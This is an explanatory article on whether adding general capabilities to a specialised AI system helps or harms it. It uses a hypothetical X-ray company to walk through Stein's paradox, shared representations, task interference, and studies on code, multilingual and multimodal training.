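# Does adding general capabilities to a specialised AI system help or harm it? Evidence on transfer, cost, opacity and trust

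## What "general" and "specialised" mean, and the two opposing claims

A specialised AI system, such as a chess engine or a spam filter, offers its users one task or a small, stated set of tasks. A general AI system, such as the chat assistant ChatGPT, takes a wide, open-ended range of requests. Developers often add capabilities to a system that already does one job well, and researchers disagree about how this affects its performance on that job. Some expect the wider system to cost more, be harder to understand and deserve less trust. Others expect that what a system learns in one domain will improve its performance in the rest.

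An imaginary company has a system that reads chest X-rays. A hospital sends an image and gets back a list of findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, or a note that nothing is abnormal. The system does this well, so the hospitals ask the company to make it write the full report, read CT and MRI scans, and answer any question a doctor types in.

The system is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an automatic procedure gradually changes these numbers to improve the network's outputs. Six terms describe most of what can happen to the network next.

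| Term | Meaning | Example at the X-ray company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | The first and largest stage of training, usually on broad data | A network learns to fill in missing pieces of millions of assorted images and texts before it meets a single diagnosis |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples | Engineers go on training that network with 50,000 chest X-rays and the findings that radiologists attached to them |
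| Reinforcement learning | Training that scores a model's own attempts and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely | The model drafts several reports on one X-ray, radiologists score them, and the better drafts become more likely |
| Transfer | A gain on one task caused by training on another | Practice on CT scans makes the model better at spotting lung nodules in X-rays |
| Interference, or negative transfer | A loss on one task caused by training on another at the same time | A network learns X-rays and brain scans together and reads X-rays worse than it would have done with X-rays alone |
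| Forgetting | A loss of an existing skill caused by later training on something else | After a month of training on conversation, the finished X-ray reader starts to miss broken ribs |

### Four ways to add a capability

"Adding capabilities" could mean four engineering projects, each with different risks. The company could train a new network from scratch on X-rays, other scans and medical text together. Transfer and interference are both possible, but forgetting is less of a worry because the new network has no existing skill to lose.

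It could also replace its own network with a general pretrained model, which another developer has already trained on a vast mix of text and images, and fine-tune that model on X-rays. The system might still offer hospitals only the tasks it did before, even though its training is now broad.

Keeping the X-ray reader and training it further on the new domains looks cheaper, but it risks forgetting, because each new round of training changes the parameters that hold the old skill.

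Or the company could leave the X-ray reader alone and connect it to other modules, such as a separate model for CT scans and a language model that turns findings into a report and handles the conversation. The X-ray reader's parameters don't change, so it produces the same findings on the same images. But the combined system can still fail in new ways. The language model might send a scan to the wrong module or misstate a correct finding in the report.

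The line between one broad network and several connected ones is less clear than this suggests. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, point to models that look like single generalists from the outside but route each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. The paper attributes these models' best performance to that internal specialisation. Still, evidence about one of these projects doesn't automatically apply to another. For example, an experiment in which further training wipes out an old skill isn't evidence against connecting modules.

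### Rival definitions of generality

Under the European Union's AI Act, a system is more "general-purpose" the more varied its uses are. But uses are hard to count, because the count depends on how they are described. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next fragment of text", and the model looks broad or narrow depending on which description is chosen. If "social media" is the right level of description, ordinary encryption code should count as even more general-purpose than the model.

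They also discuss a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied general intelligence to the money a system makes. They point out that this standard would make Aladdin, the asset manager BlackRock's software, far more general than language models, which is not what anyone means by "general".

They prefer to count the tasks that external users can ask the system to perform. As a rough guide, they use the list of functions in its application programming interface (API), the set of calls that outside software can make to it. They admit that this isn't fully rigorous. It can also undercount tasks, because an open text box is one function through which a user can ask for a poem, a tax calculation or a second opinion on a scan. The count works only if it covers the tasks people can request rather than the functions they use to request them.

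With that repair, the definition is useful, and it allows a system with one narrow function to be enormous. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors cite software for training recommender models, which pick the next video or product to show someone, with up to 100 trillion parameters. They compare such a recommender, which still offers its users one service, to a large firm that runs accounting, sales and personnel departments to sell a single thing. The X-ray company would be in the same position if it rebuilt on a giant pretrained model and still sold only chest X-ray findings.

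A chat assistant may try to interpret any X-ray that a user uploads, but its interpretation may be worthless. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this problem by defining generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", as quoted in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Their scheme has only two categories, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels.

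A quite different tradition ignores the number of tasks and looks at how a system copes with new ones. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His reason is that a developer with unlimited training data, or enough built-in knowledge, can "buy" any level of skill at a given task, so the skill alone reveals little about what the system would do with something unfamiliar. He grades systems by the novelty they can handle:

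- A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible position doesn't generalise at all, because nothing can surprise it.
- A classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs, after training on many similar ones, shows local generalisation.
- A car that could drive itself anywhere, including in situations its designers never foresaw, would show broad generalisation.
- Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019 Chollet credited only humans, and possibly other intelligent species, with this.

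The X-ray reader is a case of local generalisation, and it would still be one if it learned forty more types of scan, each from its own labelled examples. Chollet makes the same criticism of tests that cover many tasks, because if developers know the tasks in advance, a test with more tasks still measures only skills. But he grants that a score on one task is a good measure when that task is all anyone wants from the system. So his definition matters to the company mainly if hospitals expect its product to cope with scanners and diseases that nobody planned for.

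The same design can count as general under one of these definitions and specialised under another. Goldfeder and his co-authors sort definitions of artificial general intelligence partly by whether a system must already be able to *do* tasks or be able to *learn* them. They favour learning, measured by speed, and want systems that pick up new jobs quickly and then specialise. Chollet's measure would put such a system well towards the general end, while a count of the tasks it offers might put it at the specialised end. The count is more practical for a developer deciding what to add to a product, because the developer directly controls what the product offers.

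### Breadth, scale and autonomy

Breadth is the number of kinds of task that a developer trains a system for or offers to its users. Scale is the number of parameters in the system and the amount of data and computation that go into it. A system can have large scale but little breadth, as the giant recommender does.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and grade it separately from generality. Their six-step scale runs from systems that can act only as their operator dictates to systems that perform all their tasks without oversight. Among the systems they profile, Waymo's self-driving cars do one job without a driver, while ChatGPT-3.5 would attempt almost any written task but only when a user prompted it. They add that the same underlying model can have very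 different effects on the world depending on the tools and surroundings its developers give it.

In practice all three tend to change together, which spoils many comparisons. Suppose the X-ray company replaces its old network with a general model that is a hundred times larger, has learned from far more data, and can order follow-up scans on its own. If the new system finds more tumours, its conversational ability and general knowledge may have helped, or the improvement may come entirely from its size. A higher electricity bill probably comes from the size. If the radiologists are nervous, the reason may be that the system can order scans. None of this would settle whether *breadth* helps or harms. Testing that requires widening the range of tasks while holding the rest as steady as possible, which is expensive with large models.

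### The two positions

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine argue for specialisation. They say most of the usual objections to it concern people, since narrow, repetitive work bores workers and damages their health, but an algorithm doesn't get bored. They accept that companies gain by bundling many services together, but say that this leaves customers dependent on a few powerful suppliers. They also draw on the economists Adam Smith, who saw productivity rise as workers divided up a job, and David Ricardo, who showed that even a weaker producer is worth having if it concentrates on what it does best. They add that broad models are easier to attack and harder to specify. They find the statistical argument for learning from pooled data, known as Stein's paradox, very compelling, but say it ignores the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. They also acknowledge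 that a tool fitted too closely to one setting can stop working outside it. Goldfeder and colleagues argue from performance, saying that with limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task should beat a system that spreads itself over many. Their main example is AlphaFold, the program that transformed the prediction of protein structures.

The classic text on the other side is *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concludes that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Search and self-play succeeded in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat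 systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and computer vision researchers eventually dropped hand-designed features too. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. He argues that built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then stalls, and the researchers who spent their time on it fall behind those who worked on search and learning. He wants developers to build in only the methods by which a system can discover things for itself. Supporters of general systems go further and argue that if one method can learn anything, it should be trained on everything, so that each domain helps the others.

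Sutton does not take that further step in his essay. His examples concern general *methods*, and the 1997 chess program played only chess. Goldfeder and his co-authors explicitly agree with him. They argue that a developer with more computation needs to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but that the system still benefits from a focus on proteins. The two camps are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, but they still disagree about whether concentrating on one domain helps once nobody is building in knowledge of that domain by hand. AlphaFold shows how good a specialised system can get, but not whether broader training would have made it better or worse.

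The dispute is easier to handle as four questions, each of which the X-ray company could test. The performance question is whether the widened system catches more or fewer of the collapsed lungs than the old one on the same set of unseen chest X-rays. The cost question is how much money and energy the system takes to train and then to run on each image, and the fair comparison may be with several specialised systems that together do the same work. The opacity question is whether widening the system makes it harder for a researcher to look inside the network and find out why it reported a tumour. The trust question is whether a hospital can rely on the system, which a good average score doesn't establish. The hospital needs to know how the system will behave on the patients it actually gets, whether training for conversation has changed the way it reads scans without anyone noticing, and whether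 anyone can state what it must do precisely enough to check that it does it. The answers to the four questions can differ, and a system might well read X-rays better while becoming more expensive to run and harder to explain.

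## What theory says about learning several tasks together

The mathematical case for broad learning starts with Stein's paradox. In the mid-1950s the statistician Charles Stein proved that anyone estimating three or more unknown quantities can lower the total expected error by estimating them together, even if the quantities are unrelated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found this argument compelling, but it is less useful to a developer than it seems.

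### Stein's paradox

Suppose the X-ray company wants to estimate how much the rate of abnormal scans at each of ten hospitals differs from the national rate. It has one small sample from each hospital. Let θ be the true differences and x the measured ones, in units where the sampling noise has variance 1. If the company uses each hospital's measurement as its estimate, the expected squared error is 1 per hospital and 10 in total.

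Stein and his student Willard James developed a better formula in 1961:

estimate = (1 − (p − 2) / |x|²) × measurement

Here p is the number of quantities and |x|² is the sum of the squared measurements. The formula multiplies every measurement by the same number, usually between 0 and 1, so it pulls all ten estimates towards zero, which here is the national rate.

Shrinking works because noise spreads the measurements out. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* (Efron and Hastie, 2016) shows that the sum of the squared measurements exceeds the sum of the squared true values by p on average, and shrinking the measurements removes this excess. The company needs all ten measurements to judge how much to shrink, and this is the only way one hospital's data affect another's estimate.

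Efron (2010), in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, derives the exact total error, which is p minus (p − 2)² times the average value of 1/|x|². The subtracted part is positive whenever p is at least 3, whatever the true values are. That average is never smaller than 1/(p − 2 + |θ|²), where |θ|² is the sum of the squared true values, so the total error is at most

p − (p − 2)² / (p − 2 + |θ|²)

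For the ten hospitals this gives:

| Sum of squared true differences | Total error, separate estimates | Total error, James–Stein (at most) | Saving (at least) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (every hospital matches the national rate) | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 10 | 10 | about 6.4 | 36% |
| 100 | 10 | about 9.4 | 6% |

The gain never quite disappears, but it's only large when the true values are close to the point the formula shrinks the estimates towards. A variant shrinks them towards the average of the measurements instead, and needs at least four quantities. With either version, the gain may be too small to notice when the quantities are unrelated.

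When the quantities are alike, the gain can be large. Efron used the batting averages of 18 baseball players over their first 45 attempts in the 1970 season to predict how each would do in the rest of it. The total squared error of the James–Stein estimates was 28% of the error from using each player's own early average as the prediction.

### The original speciality can still lose

The guarantee covers only the total, but a developer who already has a good X-ray reader cares about one estimate in particular.

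Efron shows the problem with a simulation of ten means, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the last at 4. Over 1,000 runs, the James–Stein formula cut the total error from 10.12 to 8.13, roughly what the bound predicts. Nine of the ten estimates improved, but the error on the outlying mean nearly doubled, from 1.08 to 2.04.

The harm to a single hospital can be much larger than that. Suppose 99 of 100 hospitals are exactly at the national rate and the other, a cancer centre, is 10 units above it. The squared measurements add up to about 200, so the formula multiplies every measurement by about one half, and the total expected error falls from 100 to about 51. But the estimate for the cancer centre lands near 5 when the truth is 10, and its expected squared error rises from 1 to roughly 25, which someone looking only at the total would miss.

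Efron and Hastie ran 1,000 simulations on a partly artificial version of the baseball data, and pooling lowered the total squared error by about 39%. But estimates got worse for four of the 18 players, the two best and the two worst. The typical error for the best player, Roberto Clemente, rose from 0.049 to 0.077. Efron and Hastie note that such errors would matter more if the 18 numbers were the effects of new cancer drugs rather than old batting averages.

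De Luca and Magnus (2021) trace the paradox to looking only at total error. That total is the sum of the diagonal of a matrix that records the error on each estimate and how the errors vary together. They find that the paradox disappears when the whole matrix is used instead of the sum. Any pooling formula that improves the estimate of one chosen quantity for some true values must also worsen it for others.

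A reasonable compromise is to cap how far pooling may move any one estimate from its own measurement. In Efron's example, Clemente's early average was 0.400 and his average for the rest of the season was 0.346. The plain formula predicted 0.294, and the capped version predicted 0.334. Capping reduced the overall advantage of pooling by only about 10%.

This matters for the X-ray company because its original task may well be an outlier. That task also has the most data, whereas Stein's setup assumes equal noise in every task. Fifty thousand labelled chest X-rays leave less noise to remove than a few hundred labelled brain scans, so the original task probably has less to gain from pooling than the new ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' summary of the paradox doesn't mention that the gain is in total error across tasks, which makes the argument against their position look stronger than it is.

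Efron and Hastie say that a key question in practice is which other cases to learn from. Stein's theorem doesn't help answer it, but a baseball fan would have known that Clemente didn't belong in a pool with 17 ordinary hitters.

### Sharing the cost of a representation

Stein's paradox is about a list of numbers, but a neural network has to learn more than that. To read an X-ray, it first turns the image into an internal description, called a representation, perhaps of edges, outlines and densities. It then turns that representation into findings. A network that reads several kinds of scan can use one representation for all of them, with a small separate part of the network for each task.

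Learning theorists have studied how much data this saves. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, credits Baxter (2000) and Maurer and colleagues (2016) with showing that shared representations reduce the number of examples a learner needs. The basic arithmetic is simple. If learning the representation takes b examples, learning each task's own part takes a examples, and n tasks share the representation, then each task needs roughly

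a + b/n

examples. With invented figures of 100,000 for b and 1,000 for a, a system that learns one task alone needs 101,000 examples. Ten tasks together need about 11,000 each, and a hundred tasks need about 2,000 each.

This depends on the tasks being related. Chest X-rays and chest CT scans both show lungs and ribs, so a description that suits one should partly suit the other. Chest X-rays and invoices have little in common, so if the company makes them share a small representation, it may lose accuracy without needing any less data.

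The tasks should also be varied. Ten tasks about broken bones would teach the network a lot about bones but leave the part of its representation that describes lungs almost untrained. A new task about lungs would then start nearly from scratch.

The saving in data helps only a developer who is short of it. If the company already has several million labelled chest X-rays, it can learn the representation from those alone, and training on other tasks as well changes little. The tasks that benefit most are those with few examples of their own, usually the new ones. Bounds of this kind also tend to limit the *average* error over the tasks, so, as with Stein's theorem, one task could get worse while the rest improve.

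### How tasks get in each other's way

Training changes a network's parameters in many small steps. Each task has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the error on that task would rise if each parameter increased. To reduce the error, training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. With two tasks, it usually adds their gradients, g₁ and g₂, and takes a single step in the direction opposite to their sum.

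To a first approximation, a step of size η changes the error on task 1 by

−η (|g₁|² + g₁·g₂)

The product g₁·g₂ is positive when the gradients point in similar directions and negative when they conflict. If it is negative enough to outweigh |g₁|², the error on task 1 goes up.

In a toy network with two parameters, suppose the error gradients are g₁ = (1, 0) for task 1 and g₂ = (−3, 1) for task 2. A gradient descent step on the summed error, with a small learning rate η, raises the error on task 1 by about 2η and lowers the error on task 2 by about 7η. The total error falls by about 5η, so the step improves the training objective even though it makes the network worse at task 1.

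A conflict between tasks at one training step needn't last. Another setting of the parameters may serve both tasks well, and a large network is more likely to have one. Interference becomes hard to avoid when the network is too small to have such a setting.

Dalla Riva gives an exact account of a closely related case, in which complexity has a price. The paper treats a language model as a way of grouping situations, which keeps some apart and lumps others together. Suppose that keeping two situations apart improves the model's predictions by some average amount, the gain, and that each unit of complexity costs β. The distinction is then worth keeping only if

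gain > β × h

where h depends on how common each of the two situations is relative to the other. Distinctions with the smallest gain for their cost are the first to go.

Suppose a chest X-ray model can learn to tell a fold of skin from the edge of a collapsed lung, which can look similar on an X-ray. The distinction has an average gain of 0.10, and the model keeps it only if the gain is above 0.06. If the company then makes half of the training data conversation, where skin folds never come up, the average gain falls to 0.05 and the model drops the distinction. It becomes worse at reading X-rays even though nothing in the new data contradicts the old data.

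Dalla Riva also proves that adding tasks can't remove the need for a distinction that the old tasks require. This doesn't contradict the point above, because it concerns what an ideal model must keep when complexity isn't penalised. The penalty β only models a preference for simplicity, and real training doesn't minimise exactly the objective that contains it. In a real network, a weak distinction may blur rather than vanish.

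### A theorem in favour of generalists

The same paper's "Generalist advantage" theorem appears to answer the performance question directly. It concerns a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text. Some loss is unavoidable, because even someone who knew all the relevant facts couldn't predict every word. Dalla Riva calls any loss above this minimum "excess loss", and shows that it comes from treating situations that call for different predictions as if they were the same.

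The theorem assumes that a general model has zero excess loss on an equal mixture of several tasks. The model then has zero excess loss on each task, so it matches every specialist on the specialist's own task. If a specialist treats two situations as the same but another task distinguishes them, the specialist must have positive excess loss on that other task. The general model therefore beats it on any mix of work that includes such cases.

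The reasoning is short. Excess loss can't be negative, so if the average over the tasks is zero, each task must be at zero.

But this means that the general model can at best tie with the specialist on the specialist's own task, and can beat it only on other tasks. Suppose a company wants to know whether new skills will make its X-ray reader better at reading X-rays. Under this theorem, which doesn't account for transfer, the best outcome is that the new skills do no harm.

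A small departure from the condition can also leave a large excess on one task. If the average excess over 20 tasks is 0.01 rather than zero, one task, possibly the original speciality, could have an excess of 0.2 while the other 19 have none.

Dalla Riva proves that a real model can't reach zero if it can't keep apart all the situations that its training tasks distinguish. Broader data can increase the number of distinctions the model has to keep, so adding tasks can make this condition harder to meet unless the developer also makes the model bigger. Even with a bigger model, Dalla Riva treats success as an empirical question that parameter count alone doesn't settle.

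The theorem assumes that the output makes the best possible use of every distinction the model has kept. A trained network may keep the skin fold and the collapsed lung apart internally and still write the wrong finding. Dalla Riva calls the extra loss from such errors the decoding gap and leaves open how large it is in real language models. A general model with zero excess loss could therefore perform worse than a specialist that makes better use of what it represents.

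The theorem also requires one fixed set of parameters for all tasks. If the company fine-tunes a separate copy for each product, which is sensible, the theorem does not apply.

Dalla Riva's experiments use very small language models, trained on texts such as translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*. One experiment supports a more modest claim for breadth. Models trained on computer code with the brackets removed couldn't tell properly nested brackets from scrambled ones, scoring −0.002. The score rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the code had its brackets restored, and to 0.78 when all of it did. Nobody had labelled any code as balanced or unbalanced. So a model can learn a distinction from data that contain it, without direct instruction, which is a good reason to broaden the training of a system that keeps missing something. The paper lists four results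 that its experiments check, and the generalist theorem isn't one of them.

### What the statistics leave out

Stein's theorem and the bounds on shared representations describe how much a learner can get out of its data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that these results leave out how much computation learning requires, and that a learner that uses all the data may need far more resources than one that uses a small part. They give the example of scientists, who could in principle all read everything but have instead organised themselves into specialised communities.

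This is a weak reply to Stein's paradox, because the James–Stein formula needs only one sum of squares and a few multiplications. It is stronger for neural networks, where learning from every domain can mean a much larger model and a much longer training run. How much stronger depends on the alternative, because ten specialised networks that each learn what a lung looks like also waste computation.

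El-Mhamdi and colleagues also reply that the statistical argument assumes all the pooled data are safe to learn from. They worry about privacy, because a system that learns from several datasets can combine details that identify a person even when no single dataset does. They also worry about poisoning, in which someone plants false data to distort what a system learns. Recommender systems pool the behaviour of all their users, and they say this has given fake accounts enormous influence over what billions of people see. More varied data make poisoning harder to counter, because a planted example stands out less when the genuine examples also differ widely.

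This seems the stronger of their objections. The James–Stein formula has a safeguard against crude poisoning. One extremely large false measurement makes |x|² huge, which pushes the multiplier towards 1 and leaves every other hospital with roughly its own separate estimate. The attacker can cancel the gain from combining estimates but can't do much more. A neural network trained on both hospital scans and web pages has no such built-in safeguard, so false data from the web could also make it worse at reading scans.

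## Experiments that broaden the training data

Under Dalla Riva's theorem, a general model can match a specialist on the specialist's own task but never beat it. But the theorem applies to the final trained model and doesn't address how hard that model is to reach through training. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, give an example in which small networks learn a hard task when trained on a mix of tasks but fail to learn it when trained on that task alone.

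### Learning a hard task through its parts

Each input is a string of ones and zeros, and the network has to work out whether certain positions hold an odd or an even number of ones (their parity). The training data contain only strings and correct answers, so the network must also learn which positions matter.

In a small version, each string has two control bits followed by six task bits. If only the first control bit is on, task bits 1 and 4 count. If only the second is on, task bits 2 and 6 count. If both are on, all four count. The answer is 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number. With the task bits 1 0 1 0 1 1, the answers are:

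| Control bits | Task bits that count | Their values | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 0 | 1 and 4 | 1, 0 | 1 (odd) |
| 0 1 | 2 and 6 | 0, 1 | 1 (odd) |
| 1 1 | 1, 2, 4 and 6 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 (even) |

The last row combines the two simple tasks above it. A network that can already do both has a shortcut, because it only needs to compute the parity of its two answers.

Michaud and his co-authors used four control bits and 64 task bits, with four task bits assigned to each control bit. A simple task therefore depends on four task bits, and the composite of all four tasks depends on 16. They trained 40 networks, each from a different random start, on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the composite. Within 2 billion samples, 27 learned the composite, and most of those needed about 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the composite alone, none learned it within 2 billion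 samples.

Extra computation can't explain this. Only a fifth of the mixed data were composite examples, so the networks that failed had up to five times as much training on the composite task as the networks trained on mixed data. They also went through more updates because their batches were smaller.

The likely reason is that a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still predicts their parity no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit changes the answer half the time. Training therefore gives no signal that the network is close. There are nearly 500 trillion ways to pick 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to pick four. The simple tasks act as a curriculum in which the network first learns the parity of each group of four. The composite task is then the parity of four answers it already has.

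Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer of the network solves the simple tasks and the second combines them. Consistent with this, networks with a single hidden layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Making that layer wide enough to match the two-layer network's parameter count didn't help (16 of 40 succeeded). But even single-layer networks learned faster from the mix than from the composite task alone, so combining skills across layers can't fully explain the benefit.

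Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear how often real tasks behave this way. They add that in many domains developers can train narrow models on data from that domain alone, and that a self-driving car doesn't need a large corpus of text. The simple tasks in this experiment are also parts of the composite task. For the X-ray company, the closest equivalent would be teaching the network to outline ribs and lungs before training it to detect a collapsed lung; teaching it conversation would not be comparable. A broadly trained network can also be made narrow afterwards, which the researchers go on to do by pruning.

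### Code in language models

Researchers have looked for a similar effect in language models by testing whether training on computer code improves performance on ordinary text. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma et al., 2023), an early and much-cited study, found that it did. A model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on text and code beat a text-only model of the same size on most reasoning tasks, and also beat a text-only model with 13 billion parameters.

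However, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that the model whose data included code was trained on about 42 billion tokens (fragments of text), while the text-only models were trained on about 26.5 billion. The extra data could account for some or all of the gain.

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, kept the total fixed. They trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each and replaced more and more of the text with code. Relative to a model with no code, the scores changed as follows:

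| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | Still about as good | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

So making code a quarter of the training data slightly improved reasoning and slightly reduced knowledge. The order of training mattered more. A model that trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens of mostly text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than one that trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Broader data therefore improved reasoning without more training. The training recipes followed the same pattern in models with 2.8 billion parameters.

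When code replaces text in the training data, the model gains whatever code can teach and loses whatever the missing text would have taught. Petty and colleagues separated these effects with two sets of models, each with 374 million parameters. In the "competitive" set, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, and code replaced some of the text. In the "additive" set, every model trained on all 132 billion tokens of text plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. They also trained text-only models on the same larger totals, to distinguish the effect of code from that of extra training. The X-ray company could do the same by adding CT scans to its full set of X-rays and comparing the result with a model trained on the same amount of extra X-ray data.

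Code helped the models turn sentences into logical formulas. On the harder cases of one such test, the trend line for the competitive set rose by about 15 percentage points from no code to all code. The models also got better at arithmetic with long numbers, though in the competitive set their performance peaked when code made up 40–50% of the data. But more code made the models worse at rewriting English sentences in the passive, finding what related words have in common, and answering general knowledge questions.

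Those losses also appeared in the additive experiments, where adding code didn't reduce the amount of text the models were trained on. This is better evidence of interference than anything in the competitive experiments, although these models are small and a larger one might have had the capacity for both. Petty and colleagues conclude that code is helpful on balance, but in the condition they report in most detail, the change in the average wasn't significant. Code did significantly raise the top quarter of results and widen the spread between tasks.

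At a much larger scale, training on code can harm reasoning rather than help it. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, removed either the code or the mathematics, and replaced it with more of the remaining data to keep total training equal. The model with code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics than the model without it. The two models scored almost the same on easy school problems, but the model with code scored 22.64% lower on a well-known set of competition problems.

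Zhao and colleagues attribute the conflict with earlier work to different definitions of code. They counted only standalone programs as code, so both versions of their corpus included pages that mix code with explanation. Aryabumi and colleagues had also counted web formatting languages such as HTML, whose files contain a lot of ordinary prose. On this account, the earlier gains came partly from the explanations around the code.

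That seems plausible, but the 14% figure probably overstates the harm. When Zhao and colleagues removed the code, they replaced some of it with extra mathematics, so the model without code was also trained on more of the subject being tested. An additive experiment like Petty's would separate the two effects.

Another of their experiments avoids the problem by keeping the amount of mathematical training data constant. They trained a simple classifier to recognise code, used it to find mathematical texts with a similarly rigid layout, and replaced some of the ordinary mathematical texts with these. The selected texts tend to show their working step by step. Mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average, while programming scores fell by about 1%. If the improvement comes from visible step-by-step working, a developer can get it by selecting such texts from the target domain, without adding data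 from another domain.

Averages also hide differences between tasks. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pools existing models and puts the best share of code for language reasoning at 15–25%. But *The Magic Correlations* (2026), which compares code shares of 25%, 35% and 45%, reports that more code went with worse scores on questions about the physical world and better scores on some science and social questions. Zhao and colleagues found that effects differed even within programming. Mathematical data raised scores on competition problems by 37.11% but lowered them by 17.30% on a test of reasoning about code. To know whether code will help with a particular task, a developer has to measure performance on that task.

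### Many languages in one model

Adding languages is a cleaner test than adding code because the task, predicting the next fragment of text, stays the same while the number of languages varies. In 2019 Conneau and colleagues described the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model of fixed size gets worse at each language as developers add more.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this with 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. One set of experiments paired languages. They trained a model on 42 billion tokens of a target language alone, noted its loss, and counted how many tokens a model trained half on the target and half on another language needed to match it. The transfer score is

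2 − (tokens the mixed model needs / 42 billion)

If the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens, the score is 0. Half of those tokens, 42 billion, are in the target language, so training on the second language made no difference. If the model needs 63 billion tokens, the score is 0.5, because the second language reduced the amount of target data needed. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5, because the second language increased that amount.

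Related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, helped each other most. Sharing a writing system mattered even more than belonging to the same language family. But languages hindered each other on average, with a mean score of −0.23 for pairs that shared a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that did not. The team measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much the second helped the first.

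A mixed model also needs a score above 1, not just a positive one, to use less computation than the single-language model. A score above 1 means that it matches the single-language model with fewer than 42 billion tokens in total. A Spanish score of 0.5 with Portuguese would help a developer who is running out of Spanish text, but one who has plenty and cares only about Spanish would do better to use all the available computation on Spanish.

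Longpre and colleagues also varied the number of languages and compared each model with a single-language model of the same size and the same total data, so computation was equal. The loss grew steadily as they added languages, and larger models suffered less. They fitted this formula for the loss in each language:

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of data per language. L∞ is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The positive exponent on K in the middle term reflects the curse, since more languages need more parameters. In the last term, the exponent on K is negative because of transfer, which slightly reduces the data each language needs as languages are added.

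To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs about 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total data, which is about 32% less data per language. Multiplying the two increases gives about 3.8 times the computation.

Training four separate models, each covering as many languages as the original, would take four times the computation. By this formula, training one model on all the languages instead saves nearly a third of the data but only about 4% of the training computation. The saving in data matches the theory of shared representations.

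Starting from a broad model gives an early advantage that eventually disappears. Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on a single language, either from scratch or starting from an existing multilingual model. The models trained from scratch were behind at first but overtook the others after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, even though the comparison didn't count the computation already spent on the multilingual model. The researchers offer no firm explanation. Many languages have far less text than that, so starting from a multilingual model still makes sense for them.

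### Text, images and speech

Speech and text have less in common than two languages do, and combining them seems to require a larger model before it pays. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, studied seven pairs of data types. They described the loss of a model trained on two types roughly as

joint loss = average of the two separate losses − synergy + competition

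For each pair of data types, synergy is constant, while competition shrinks as the model and its data grow. A small joint model therefore does worse than two separate models, but a large enough one does better. For speech and text, the predicted crossover is at 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens.

They checked this with models of 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, comparing joint and separate models of the same size at each step of training. The largest was just past the predicted threshold, and they expect the synergy to improve with further scale. But the measure averages speech and text, so, as with Stein's paradox, the average could improve while results on one of them get worse.

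*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the threshold exists partly because of how the formula is written. Synergy is a constant and competition shrinks, so the two must cross somewhere, and the experiments help to locate that point. The paper also notes that several studies of images and text add a separate pool of text to their paired data. This changes both the mixture and the total amount of data, so the studies can't show which change made the difference.

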